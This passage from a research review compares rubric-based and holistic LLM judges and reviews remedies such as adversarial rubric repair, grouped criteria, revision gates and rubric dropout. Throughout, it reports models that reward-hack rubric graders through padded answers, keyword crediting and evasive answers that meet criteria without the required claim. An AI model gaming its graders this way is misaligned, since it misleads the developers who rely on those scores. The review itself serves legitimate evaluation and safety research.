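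This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues stress. They followed each prompt through training and found that when an answer met more presence criteria, it also tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more false claims (0.20). They didn't train a second model on rubrics with different weights.

Results on HealthBench fit the same explanation. Its physician-written rubrics put 76.1% of their weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on the other group. On 33% of HealthBench prompts, the rubric favored the trained model while judges without it favored the untrained one, compared with 70% of prompts in the main test. The overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. But the trained model's answers also grew less on HealthBench, to 1.7 times their original length instead of 2.8, so the rubrics may not be the only reason for the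 smaller gap.

Training with a stronger verifier reduced the drop in overall rating but did not eliminate it. In medicine, the rating fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 with the weak verifier and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the best case, science with the strong verifier, the trained model won only 37.6% of comparisons made without the rubric.

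### Were the judges without the rubric right?

These judges weren't purely holistic, because their prompt listed the five dimensions in the table and described what various scores on each one mean. It also included an instruction to score an answer that "lists many items but gets several wrong" below a shorter, fully accurate one. The trained model's answers differed from the untrained model's in much the same way, so some of the 78.4% may come from that instruction. The majority might have been smaller if the judges had been asked only which answer was better.

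The correctness scale also counts errors instead of measuring their share. An answer with one false claim out of ten would get about a 5, and an answer with three out of thirty about a 3, although both are 90% accurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation with how many presence criteria an answer met (−0.01), so some of the drop in correctness may reflect longer answers. A patient is arguably still worse off reading three false claims than one, even if the model is no less accurate.

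The best-known bias of holistic judges, a preference for long answers, can't explain the result, because it would have helped the trained model. This bias may also have weakened. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of general conversations, and describes this as about a tenth the size of effects reported in 2023. Other tests still find a substantial bias in some models. In a 2026 paper also called *Judging the Judges*, three judges tended to prefer answers padded with filler, while Claude slightly preferred the originals.

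*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when holistic judges see only one response at a time, their ratings vary between repeats and bunch near the top of the scale. On a scale of 1 to 5, Llama 70B rated the better of two responses strictly higher in only about half of cases. Mahmoud and colleagues avoided much of this problem by showing their judges both answers together, in both orders.

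No physicians compared the two sets of answers, so the only human evidence is indirect. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), experts compared 100 pairs of research plans, and GPT-5-Thinking agreed with their majority on the better plan 75.3% of the time. If the trained model's answers were always better, a judge that was equally accurate on medical answers and made its errors at random would prefer the untrained model on about 25% of prompts, far below 78%. For the figure to reach 78% in that case, all three judges would have to share a bias, which the instruction about long lists might have caused. The trained model's answers were probably worse for a reader, but how much worse is less clear.

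### Reports with planted flaws

A rubric can also make up for what a holistic judge overlooks. Asgari and colleagues tested this with reports from an imaginary security program that inspects a company's cloud settings. They invented 12 companies, each with two security problems that a report had to mention, and wrote 72 reports. Of these, 24 were correct and 48 had one flaw each: a missing problem, an invented one, a problem attributed to the wrong part of the system, or an exaggerated consequence.

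The judge always had an accurate list of the company's settings. In the holistic version, it simply had to say whether the report was correct. In the others, it also received a set of yes/no checks, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. Sonnet 5.5, the main judge, gave these results:

| What the judge received | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 100% | none of those with a missing problem |
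| Six handwritten checks | 95.8% | 100% |
| The same six as one paragraph | 97.9% | 100% |
| Twelve model-written checks | 4.2% | 100% |
| The same twelve as one paragraph | 4.2% | 100% |

Two other judges were slightly better at noticing omissions without checks. Haiku 5.5 passed 10 of the 12 reports that omitted a problem, and Opus 5.5 passed nine. All three judges passed every correct report. Passing the incomplete reports is understandable, because everything in them may be true and the judges weren't asked about completeness.

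A general reminder to consider completeness wasn't enough for the judges to grade reliably. They rated groundedness, completeness and actionability from 1 to 5. With a passing mark of 4, Sonnet still passed 58.3% of the reports that omitted a problem. With a passing mark of 5, the judges caught all of those reports, but Sonnet passed only 56.2% of the correct ones, Haiku 12.5% and Opus 79.2%.

With specific checks, strictness in this test depended on what the checks required and hardly at all on which model was the judge. The three judge models passed between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports with the handwritten checks, and between 0% and 4.2% with the model-written ones.

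The perfect catch rate of the handwritten checks is less impressive because their author knew which flaws the researchers had planted. In a later test, the researchers gave each company's settings one more real security problem that the checks' author hadn't considered. The handwritten checks caught none of the 12 reports that left it out. The holistic judge graded only the original reports, so we don't know whether it would have done better on these.

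### The part played by the scoring rule

Asgari and colleagues repeated the comparison on two human-labeled datasets. RAGTruth contains answers and news summaries based on supplied texts, and the labels mark which ones make unsupported claims. SummEdits contains summaries of conversations, and some of the summaries contradict the original conversation. Opus wrote the checks, which were general questions about accuracy that applied to every item in a dataset.

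| Number of checks | RAGTruth, good passed | RAGTruth, bad caught | SummEdits, good passed | SummEdits, bad caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.6% | 88.1% | 91.1% | 76.0% |
| 3 | 77.5% | 92.5% | 86.3% | 77.4% |
| 6 | 55.6% | 96.2% | 79.5% | 80.8% |
| 10 | 41.2% | 95.0% | 76.7% | 83.6% |

The holistic judge did better here than with the security reports. Its two rates for RAGTruth average 84%, about the same as with three checks and well above the 68% with ten. On SummEdits it scores 84%, compared with 80% with ten checks. The judge could apparently already identify unsupported claims, so general questions about accuracy added little. In the security test, by contrast, the handwritten checks specified what a particular report had to contain.

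One check on RAGTruth, which prohibited inferences beyond what the source directly supports, failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions, depending on the run. Adding "so ice is less dense" to a source's statement that water expands as it freezes is an inference, for example. RAGTruth's annotators accepted such light inferences, which are hard to avoid when an answer draws on several passages.

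The scoring rule made this check much more harmful. The judge passed 41.2% of faithful responses when each had to meet all ten requirements separately, but 75.0% when it read the same requirements as one paragraph and gave a single verdict. Under the all-must-pass rule, one doubtful inference fails the whole response, so even small rejection rates on each check add up. With a single verdict, the judge can still pass a response that contains such an inference.

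The paragraph made no difference for the model-written security checks because their requirements were clear-cut. If a report doesn't recommend a fix, a judge will usually notice in either format. Allowing one failed check did help, letting most correct reports pass under a model-written rubric that had rejected nearly all of them.

A test set made up mostly of flawed reports can hide this strictness. Under all-must-pass, the same rubric caught 98.6% of flawed reports but passed only 5.6% of correct ones. On a test set that is 90% flawed, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 98.6% + 0.1 × 5.6%, or about 89%. In the later test, the handwritten checks caught 83.3% of flawed reports and passed 97.2% of correct ones, yet their accuracy on the 90% flawed set would be only about 85%. Developers who plant flaws in most of their test responses could therefore choose a rubric that rejects nearly everything.

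All of these judges were Claude models. There were few correct security reports, so differences of a few points may be chance, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too large to be chance.

### Ordinary essays and answers

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of using a rubric for RAND, an American research organization. They used four sets of responses that experts had already scored:

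- **PERSUADE:** school essays
- **HarmBench:** chatbot replies to harmful requests, scored for how far they comply
- **BioTAQ:** answers to advanced biology questions
- **TwistDNA:** records of AI agents trying to order DNA

In the simplest method, called "single rubric", the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score. Two other methods split the grading into parts. For PERSUADE and HarmBench, a language model turned the rubric into smaller weighted criteria. For the other two sets, the judge checked the rubric's items one at a time and a program added up the results. The table shows the average error as a share of the scale.

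| Responses | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, divided | GPT-4o mini, whole rubric | GPT-4o mini, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 13.4% | 13.6% | 12.9% | 16.7% |
| HarmBench | 9.8% | 23.5% | 14.6% | 25.1% |
| BioTAQ | 12.0% | 14.4% | 17.5% | 14.8% |
| TwistDNA | 3.8% | 8.6% | 10.5% | 13.1% |

The single score was usually closer to the experts' score, but an exception was BioTAQ, where dividing the rubric helped the weaker judges. Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 26.3% to 15.5%, possibly because small models have trouble with as many as 22 items in one prompt. However, BioTAQ has only 48 answers, and most of its differences could be due to chance.

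Dev and colleagues recommend the single-rubric method as the default. In their summary, they credit it with lowering the error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but that figure is the difference between stronger and weaker judges given the same single rubric, not between formats. The table is better evidence, and it supports the recommendation for large models, at least those of that generation.

All five methods include the rubric, so RAND's study can't show whether a rubric helps. The average errors in the table also don't show whether marks were too high or too low. Dev and colleagues chart that bias separately.

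Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, come closer to comparing grading with and without a rubric. They had five open models grade student essays from three collections. On ASAP 2.0, which has one overall mark per essay, the best model's agreement with human graders was 0.60, where 1 is perfect. On the other two, which have separate marks for qualities such as grammar and organization, the best agreement was 0.41 and 0.32.

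This gap may mean that overall marks are easier to get right than separate ones. But each collection contains different essays by different students, so the essays with separate marks may have been harder to grade, or their human marks less consistent.

The cleaner comparison graded the same essays with two prompts. The short prompt gave the judge only the scale and the names of any qualities to mark, and the long prompt added the full rubric. For ASAP 2.0, the short prompt asked for a holistic rating from 1 to 6 without any criteria.

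| Judge | Agreement, scale only | Agreement, full rubric | Average bias, scale only | Average bias, full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.137 | 0.261 | −1.45 | −1.11 |

The rubric improved agreement for all five judges. It also made them less harsh, moving the average bias closer to zero. Holistic judges passed incomplete security reports but marked ordinary school essays too low, so they are not inherently lenient. Without a rubric, a judge has to infer the standard and can set it too low or too high.

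With separate marks, the full rubric was less useful. On one collection, it lowered agreement for all five judges. On the other, it lowered agreement for two, raised it for two and left one unchanged. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better for separate marks, which fits the results on the first collection better than those on the second.

### Pairs of responses that are hard to judge

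Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, had judges choose the better of two responses in 1,147 pairs, using human preferences as the standard. Each judge worked without a rubric, then with one it had written itself, and finally with one written by people. Neither kind of author saw the responses while writing. These are some of the results:

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
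|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Holistic judges score poorly in the first column, where picking at random would score 50%, but the researchers selected pairs that would expose these judges' failures. In many pairs, the worse response was at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident. The results show that a good rubric can correct errors caused by these features, but not how often holistic judges make such errors in ordinary use.

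The gap between the last two columns is stronger evidence, because both involve a rubric. Human rubrics raised accuracy by 22 to 28 points over model-written ones for all seven judges, so a major weakness was deciding what to look for. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the rate. A model-written rubric checked the arithmetic instead, so a response that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

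Even with human rubrics, the judges were wrong in at least 15% of pairs. Sometimes a judge found that a response failed an essential requirement but still chose it because it had a better explanation. In other cases, the judge counted the criteria each response met, as if all were equally important.

Every judge in *RubricBench* did better with its own rubric than with none, but model-written rubrics don't always help. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 350 pairs from JudgeBench, a set of difficult questions. GPT-4o chose correctly 55.6% of the time without a rubric, 42.9% with simple model-written rubrics, and 72.4% with rubrics written by the paper's more careful method. The results may conflict partly because of how the pairs were selected. *RubricBench* favors pairs that holistic judges get wrong,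 so a mediocre rubric has more errors to correct and fewer correct verdicts to overturn.

In *RubricRAG* (2026), human rubrics specific to each question also beat both vaguer rubrics and no rubric. But careful human rubrics don't always do better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used models to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, then had practicing attorneys evaluate them. When the attorneys compared answers in pairs, the resulting order had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended one, compared with only 0.150 when they scored answers with a rubric. LLM judges showed the same pattern.

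The attorneys' two methods differed in more than the rubric, because they compared answers in one and scored them separately in the other. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, mentions a test on American exams in which a judge that used a rubric to compare answers did about as well as one that used a rubric to score them separately. The attorneys might therefore have done just as well if they had used the rubric to compare answers.

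### When the wording of a rubric affects the verdict

A judge should base its verdict on how the response relates to the criterion. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, trained a small classifier to predict Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts from the criteria alone. The classifier did better than chance on HealthBench and on a set of research questions.

This alone doesn't prove that the judge did anything wrong. Even a perfect judge's verdicts would be somewhat predictable, because most models can meet a criterion that requires a polite tone, and far fewer can meet one that requires an exact dose.

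The researchers therefore ran two further tests. In the first, another model wrote one response that met a criterion and one that violated it. Qwen changed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 such pairs. In the second, the response stayed the same and the model reversed the meaning of the criterion. Qwen changed its verdict 16.8% of the time for one model's responses and 32.2% for another's.

The second test is harder to interpret. Suppose the criterion changes from "states that ice is less dense than water" to "states that ice is denser than water". An answer that never mentions density fails both, so a judge should fail it both times. But a judge that passes the same answer both times is crediting keywords, because it has matched the topic and not the claim. Bagaria and colleagues report how often the verdict changed, which doesn't separate the two cases. The first test avoids this problem,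 though the small model that wrote the responses may have made mistakes. Qwen2.5-7B is also a weak judge, so newer models would probably do much better.

Stronger judges can be sensitive to wording too. One of RAND's five methods had a language model rewrite the rubric to be clearer and more structured. GPT-4.1's error hardly changed on essays, but on HarmBench it rose from 9.8% to 43.6%. *When Rubrics Backfire* describes natural-looking rubric edits that kept the original criteria and passed the usual validation tests, but reduced accuracy by up to 27.9% on the kind of task the judge was meant to grade.

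Agreement among judges isn't a reliable check either. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying the wording of rubrics made judges agree more with each other but not more with people.

### Which errors each format makes more often

This table covers only comparisons on the same responses. "Unknown" means that there seems to be no published test of this kind.

| Error | More common with | Evidence |
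|---|---|---|
| Passing an answer that omits something required | Holistic judges | Asgari and colleagues, on invented security reports |
| Preferring a longer answer with more false claims | Rubrics that mostly reward content | Mahmoud and colleagues, with no human comparison |
| Failing a correct answer over one criterion | All-must-pass checklists | Asgari and colleagues, on three datasets |
| Marking ordinary essays too low | Holistic judges | Kucia and colleagues, with five open models |
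| Preferring a worse answer that looks better | Holistic judges | Zhang and colleagues, on pairs selected to show this |
| Keyword crediting | Unknown | No paired test |
| Form-only satisfaction | Unknown | No paired test that isolates it |
| Rejecting a correct answer that differs from the reference | Probably reference-guided judges | Yeadon and colleagues, but the difference was small when the reference was correct |
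| Crediting hedged answers or lists of candidates | Unknown | No paired test |

The missing test for keyword crediting would be easy to run. Researchers could add a criterion's terms to weak answers so that the answers still don't make the required claim, then have the same judge grade the original and edited versions with and without the rubric. If the added terms raised scores equally in both conditions, the rubric wouldn't be the cause of the increase.

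## Remedies that have been tested

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by changing the rubric, the way models revise it, the judge's instructions or the training process. They have also retrieved facts to supplement references, added doctored answers to a grader's examples, used stronger verifiers and shortened the grading prompt. Most of the remedies below improved the measure their designers chose, but few of the tests used manipulated responses.

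### Attacking a draft rubric

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use attacks to write better rubrics. Their system, RubricArmor, starts from a model-written draft and repeats these steps up to seven times:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes its defect.
2. A verifier grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
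3. A quality judge sees the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric, and decides whether the defect is real and serious.
4. A repair agent changes the rubric. The change stands only if the answer now fails a criterion and a reviewer approves the new wording.

In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The draft rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

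On nine sets of paired answers, graders using the draft rubrics picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 77.1% for the repaired rubrics and 74.0% for the strongest rival method. The rubrics barely grew (from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one benchmark), so the gain came from better criteria. Writing out the bad answer also helped, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible defects.

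Training results were more mixed. AlpacaEval 2.0 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. On this test, the length-adjusted win rate of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model was 15.6% before training, 18.2% after training with the draft rubrics and 24.3% after training with the repaired ones. The corresponding figures for the newer Qwen3-4B were 40.0%, 41.7% and 42.4%.

All of these tests used ordinary answers. Nobody tested the finished rubrics against a new attacker, so the improvement in resistance to attack is unknown. Roy and colleagues measured this for their own repairs, which made attacks only modestly less successful. The paired answers came with their own labels, so accuracy was measured against an independent standard. Inside the loop, however, the same model served as the attacker, the quality judge and the repair agent, so all three roles could miss the same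 flaws. The main overhead is several model calls per round for every question, but the loop runs only once, before training.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) also looks for bad answers that a rubric would pass. The system drafts five rubrics and keeps the one whose criteria best separate a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then writes deliberately weak answers whose flaws the rubric may miss. A reviewer given only the question and one of these answers lists the answer's defects, and each defect that the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. Finally, the system deletes criteria that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one, or that an evasive answer could meet. On the ice question, "discusses density" should be deleted, because the evasive answer "it depends on the density" would meet that criterion.

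To test the rubrics, the researchers ranked eight models' answers by each generated rubric and by an expert's rubric. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings on four benchmarks.

| Stage | Correlation with expert rubrics | Criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Average first draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
| Best draft, with gaps filled | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Criteria from weak answers added | 0.388 | 28.3 |
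| Criteria from omissions in good answers added | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Misleading criteria deleted | 0.408 | 26.7 |

The weak answers produced the largest single gain. A second round raised the correlation to 0.428, above the best rival method's 0.393 but still far too low to reproduce an expert's ranking.

Tkachenko and colleagues also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on HealthBench questions. With Rubricon's rubrics, it scored 4.5% higher on new questions than with the rival's, and the advantage remained when two other verifiers regraded the answers. The scores were based on physicians' criteria that were independent of Rubricon. The researchers scored only ordinary answers and used the weak answers only to build the rubrics.

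### Grouping criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the content of the criteria but changes how they combine. Its method, ProRubric, applies the all-must-pass rule within each of two to five groups of criteria. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", which cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

The researchers did test this remedy on manipulated responses. The table shows how their edits to clinical answers changed the reward under the weighted sum and two grouped versions.

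| Edit | Weighted sum | Groups, original wording | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Grouping alone removed the reward for naming an item. ProRubric, which also rewrites each group as a single description, restored a little of that reward, but its failure clauses heavily penalized the needless test. Deleting the most important advice still lowered the score very little.

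The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and scored it on physician-written criteria not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, the model trained on a weighted sum 26.0 and the model trained with ProRubric 36.8. ProRubric recovered about 38% of the loss, but the model still did much worse on these criteria than before training. Its score on HealthBench's ordinary rubrics rose from 26.6 to 35.0, so training did improve other qualities. A model other than the training judge scored the answers, but no clinicians read them.

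Training with a judge that gave one score for the whole original list was simpler and worked about as well, recovering nearly 40% of the loss. A model trained to imitate good answers from the same rubric dataset, without reinforcement learning, scored higher than it did before training.

### Letting a model revise its own rubric

RubricArmor and Rubricon both use models to find faults in model-written criteria. Asgari and colleagues used their security reports and the all-must-pass rule to test the effect of having a model simply review a rubric for ambiguity and gaps.

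One test began with handwritten checks that passed 97% of correct reports. After four rounds of review by Opus 5.5, the checks passed only 6% in one run and 11% in another. They passed 6% after review by Haiku 5.5 and 64% after review by Sonnet 5.5. Most of the checks added during review required advice on fixing the problems, which was not part of the task.

The opposite happened to a second rubric, which Opus had improved after seeing 36 labeled reports. Opus had used the labels to add a question about whether a report mentioned every other real weakness. During review, Opus deleted this question in nearly every case, once calling it "vague", and the share of unexpected omissions caught using the rubric fell from 100% to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Only a reviewer limited to deleting or merging checks harmed neither rubric.

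Testing the rubric on reports the model wrote didn't reveal the problem. The judge gave the verdict the model intended on at least 71 of 72 tests in every round, but it still failed 94% of genuinely correct reports under the rubric. The model had written the "correct" test reports to its own standard, including the unrequested advice. RubricArmor runs a similar risk because one model plays most of the roles, although its gains on independently labeled answers show that this setup can work. It also scores answers by the share of criteria met, so an unnecessary criterion lowers a good answer's score instead of failing it outright.

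### Dividing the blame for a failed answer

To find out which checks are useful, Asgari and colleagues divide responsibility for each failed answer equally among the checks that failed it. If two checks failed an answer, each gets one half. The resulting shares are Shapley values, a standard way to divide a joint result among the members of a group. Each member's share is its average contribution over every order in which the members could join.

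Let $F$ be the set of checks that failed an answer. A smaller rubric $S$, made of some of the checks, also fails the answer if it contains at least one member of $F$:

$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \cap F \ne \emptyset \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

We now add the checks one at a time in random order. A check outside $F$ never changes the verdict, so its value is 0. A check in $F$ changes the verdict only if it comes first among the members of $F$. Each of the $|F|$ checks that failed the answer is equally likely to come first, so this happens with probability $1/|F|$. That probability is the check's Shapley value, which completes the proof.

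Suppose a teacher grades four ice answers and then applies the three ice criteria under an all-must-pass rule:

| Answer | Teacher | Criteria that fail it | Share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Surface tension holds ice up." | wrong | density, expansion, lattice | 1/3 |
| "The molecules of ice form an open lattice, which warm water pushes up." | wrong | density, expansion | 1/2 |
| "Water expands as it freezes, and its molecules form an open lattice, so ice is denser." | wrong | density | 1 |
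| "Ice is less dense than water because water expands as it freezes." | right | lattice | 1 |

A share counts as credit if it comes from a wrong answer and as blame if it comes from a right one. Credit is about 1.83 (1/3 + 1/2 + 1) for the density criterion, 0.83 for the expansion criterion and 0.33 for the lattice criterion, which also has a blame of 1. The credits add up to 3, the number of wrong answers caught.

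The density criterion has a "unique catch" because the third answer would pass without it. Removing the expansion criterion would change no verdict. Removing the lattice criterion would let the right answer pass without letting any more wrong answers through. But these four answers can't show that a criterion is useless, since it may catch an error that none of them contains.

In the security experiment, the reviewing models mostly deleted useful checks. Of the 186 checks they deleted, 78 had caught something that no other check caught, and only two had ever helped to fail a correct report.

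### Gates for rubric revisions

Asgari and colleagues then tried four rules, or gates, for accepting revisions. They set the rules with labeled reports on four companies and measured the results on eight others. The last two columns show the effect on the handwritten rubric and on the one improved with labels.

| Gate | What it blocks | Correct reports passed (handwritten rubric) | Unexpected omissions caught (rubric improved with labels) |
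|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | A whole revision that does worse on labeled reports | 70.8% in one run, otherwise unchanged | 100% |
| Provenance | Changes to checks that came from people or labels, and new checks that fail most reports | 83.3% in one run | 100% |
| Shapley | Deleting a check with a unique catch, or adding one with blame | 83.3% to 100% | 25% to 50% |
| Shapley and provenance | Anything that either of those two blocks | 91.7% to 95.8% | 100% |

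The Shapley gate failed to protect the question about other weaknesses because each company had only one labeled report that could show the question's value. The gate left that report out when deciding its verdict, so the question seemed to catch nothing. Adding the provenance rule fixed this. The combined gate kept nine of the ten rubrics within five points of their starting quality. The tenth passed 58% of correct reports instead of 75%.

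Results on human-labeled data were less consistent. The RAGTruth rubric initially passed 71.4% of faithful answers. After two rounds of unrestricted review, it still passed 71.4% with the combined gate, but 48.2% without a gate. On SummEdits, the share of good summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 68.6% with the gate and to 58.8% without it.

Because a gate mainly preserves the starting rubric, it can also preserve its gaps. After Opus revised the handwritten checks with a gate, they still caught none of the unexpected omissions. Ungated revision raised the figure to 92%, but the checks then failed nearly every correct report. The test reports contained planted flaws but were not written to exploit the rubric. The labels were independent of the judge. Getting enough of them is the main burden, since the researchers recommend at least two examples of each rare flaw in each setting.

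### Making the judge produce evidence

Unlike the systems described so far, RULERS, introduced in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026), constrains how the judge grades. It turns a rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. For each item, the judge decides whether the required feature is absent, partly present or clearly present, and cites evidence from the text. A program checks the citations, and a statistical model fitted to 200 human-scored examples then converts the results into a final score.

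On a set of school essays, GPT-4o-mini's agreement with human graders (where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.458 with a direct rating to 0.708 with RULERS. Using human-scored examples to adjust the direct ratings raised agreement to 0.541, so some of the gain came from those examples. The evidence step contributed little, since removing it lowered agreement to 0.683 on the essays and by 0.02 to 0.05 across four datasets, which could be chance.

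*AutoSCORE*, by Wang, Ding and colleagues, divides grading between two model calls. The first extracts whatever the rubric asks for from the answer, and the second assigns a score using the extract, the rubric and the full answer. In the paper's example, a student concludes that one plastic stretched the most and suggests two improvements: naming the type of plastic and stating the weight on each clamp. The extract lists only the second improvement, and the answer gets 2 points out of 3. Leaving out the first may have been right, since naming the plastic hardly improves the experiment, but the extract lets a reader see why the answer lost a point.

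AutoSCORE's developers report better agreement with human graders in most of their tests on 6,656 student answers. In a later comparison by Hong and colleagues, AutoSCORE agreed with people better than a direct rating did in only four of 16 combinations of dataset and model. That comparison came from a rival team and used other datasets, so it doesn't refute the original results, but the benefit may not carry over well.

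Both systems used human scores as the standard, so the check was independent of the judge. Neither was tested on manipulated responses, and Hong and colleagues warn that a transparent, standardized grader may be easier to exploit.

### Whether quotation stops keyword crediting

A program can check that a quotation occurs in the answer, but not that the quotation shows the criterion is met. The term list about ice contains the words "less dense", so a judge could quote them and give credit. The judge could also quote a whole sentence about density from the reversed answer, although it means the opposite of what the criterion requires. Both quotations are genuine, but the judge can still give credit for keywords when it interprets them.

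Requiring the judge to quote the answer should help more when the judge would otherwise supply a missing claim itself, as GPT-4 did when it worked out a diagnosis and credited the student with it. With nothing to quote, the judge would have to withhold credit or cite something that visibly doesn't support the claim. Unstated claims were a minority of the verifier errors that Mahmoud and colleagues sorted, so the improvement could be real but limited. Nobody has tested RULERS or AutoSCORE on such answers.

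Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether judges still give credit when the required content is missing. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met a particular criterion, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases where it had credited the original, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the general remarks instead, the figures were 93.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 95.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. The required content therefore had little influence on the verdict.

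In one example, a heart patient asks how often to have checkups and whether this varies by region. The criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gives credit to an answer that says only that guidelines differ between regions. Requiring the judge to quote supporting text might not have prevented this error, because it could have quoted the sentence about guidelines.

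One remedy asks the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether the evidence supports it. The answer's credit for that criterion is the lowest of the three. A sentence on the right topic is then not enough to earn credit, provided that the judge scores content and evidence accurately. Models trained with the full system scored 6 to 20 points higher on PubMedQA, a medical test with fixed answers, than models trained with an ordinary judge. The test is an independent check on the trained models, but the gain can't be attributed to the scoring rule alone, because the system also rewrites criteria, changes their weights and adds a separate reward for facts.

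A judge can point to the right passage without understanding the fault. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested models that review documents for clauses no longer in force. When any objection counted as a catch, a Qwen model caught 62% of the faults and a Gemma model 76%. When the model also had to give the right reason, the rates fell to 33% and 24%, although nearly all the objections named the right clause. These figures are rough, because the automatic scorer agreed with a human annotator on only 35 of 50 replies.

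A quotation check can also wrongly reject a good answer if the judge misquotes it. The law exam grader proposed in *SoK* treats a failed check as a system error and never deducts points for it.

### Hiding criteria during training

The last remedy, Rubric Dropout by Yang, Guo and colleagues, removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at each training step, leaving the rubric itself and the judge unchanged. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. This is meant to keep a trick that satisfies one criterion from being rewarded every time.

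Averaged over many steps, hiding criteria doesn't change which answers score above average. It adds noise, and it adds more when an answer's lead depends on few criteria. If each criterion disappears independently with probability $f$, the variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k d_k^2,$$

where $d_k$ is the answer's lead on criterion $k$ in points. With $f = 0.5$, a 6-point lead from a single criterion has a variance of 9, while the same lead spread over six criteria has a variance of 1.5. A trick that exploits one criterion should therefore be harder to learn than a general improvement. The researchers offer this as a motivation, not as a proven explanation.

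The table compares 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained with the full rubric and with about half of it hidden. "Overclaimed" criteria are those that the training judge (GPT-4o-mini) accepts and a stronger judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) rejects. The figures are averages over steps 400 to 600, except in the first row.

| | Medicine, full | Medicine, half hidden | Science, full | Science, half hidden |
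|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's best score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Stronger judge's late score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Gap between the two judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Overclaimed criteria, % | 40.4 | 37.2 | 37.3 | 29.5 |
| Training reward on the full rubric | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Hiding criteria barely reduced training reward and required no extra judge calls. It slowed the decline in the stronger judge's score but did not prevent it. In science, that score fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points with the full rubric. Hiding criteria does not correct the training judge's errors, and that judge kept accepting many criteria that it should have rejected.

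Stopping training earlier would have helped more than dropout. At its peak, the ordinary model scored better in both subjects than the dropout model did late in training. Dropout is most useful when developers can't tell when to stop, for example because they lack a strong judge or a reliable stopping signal.

The medical gains are also uncertain. In a 4-billion-parameter model, hiding half the criteria raised the late score from 23.2 to 26.2, but a second run with the same setting reached only 23.1. In the 8-billion-parameter model, hiding 20% to 50% of the criteria raised the medical score at least slightly, while hiding 60% lowered it by half a point. Science scores rose at all three model sizes, generally by more than the medical scores.

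Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria all concern density, hiding each with probability 0.5 removes all three only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and hides each group together, which removes the density requirement half the time. In the reported comparisons, Block Dropout raised the stronger judge's score by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but the 2.8-point gain was over the weaker of the two 4-billion-parameter runs. It scored 0.3 points below the better run.

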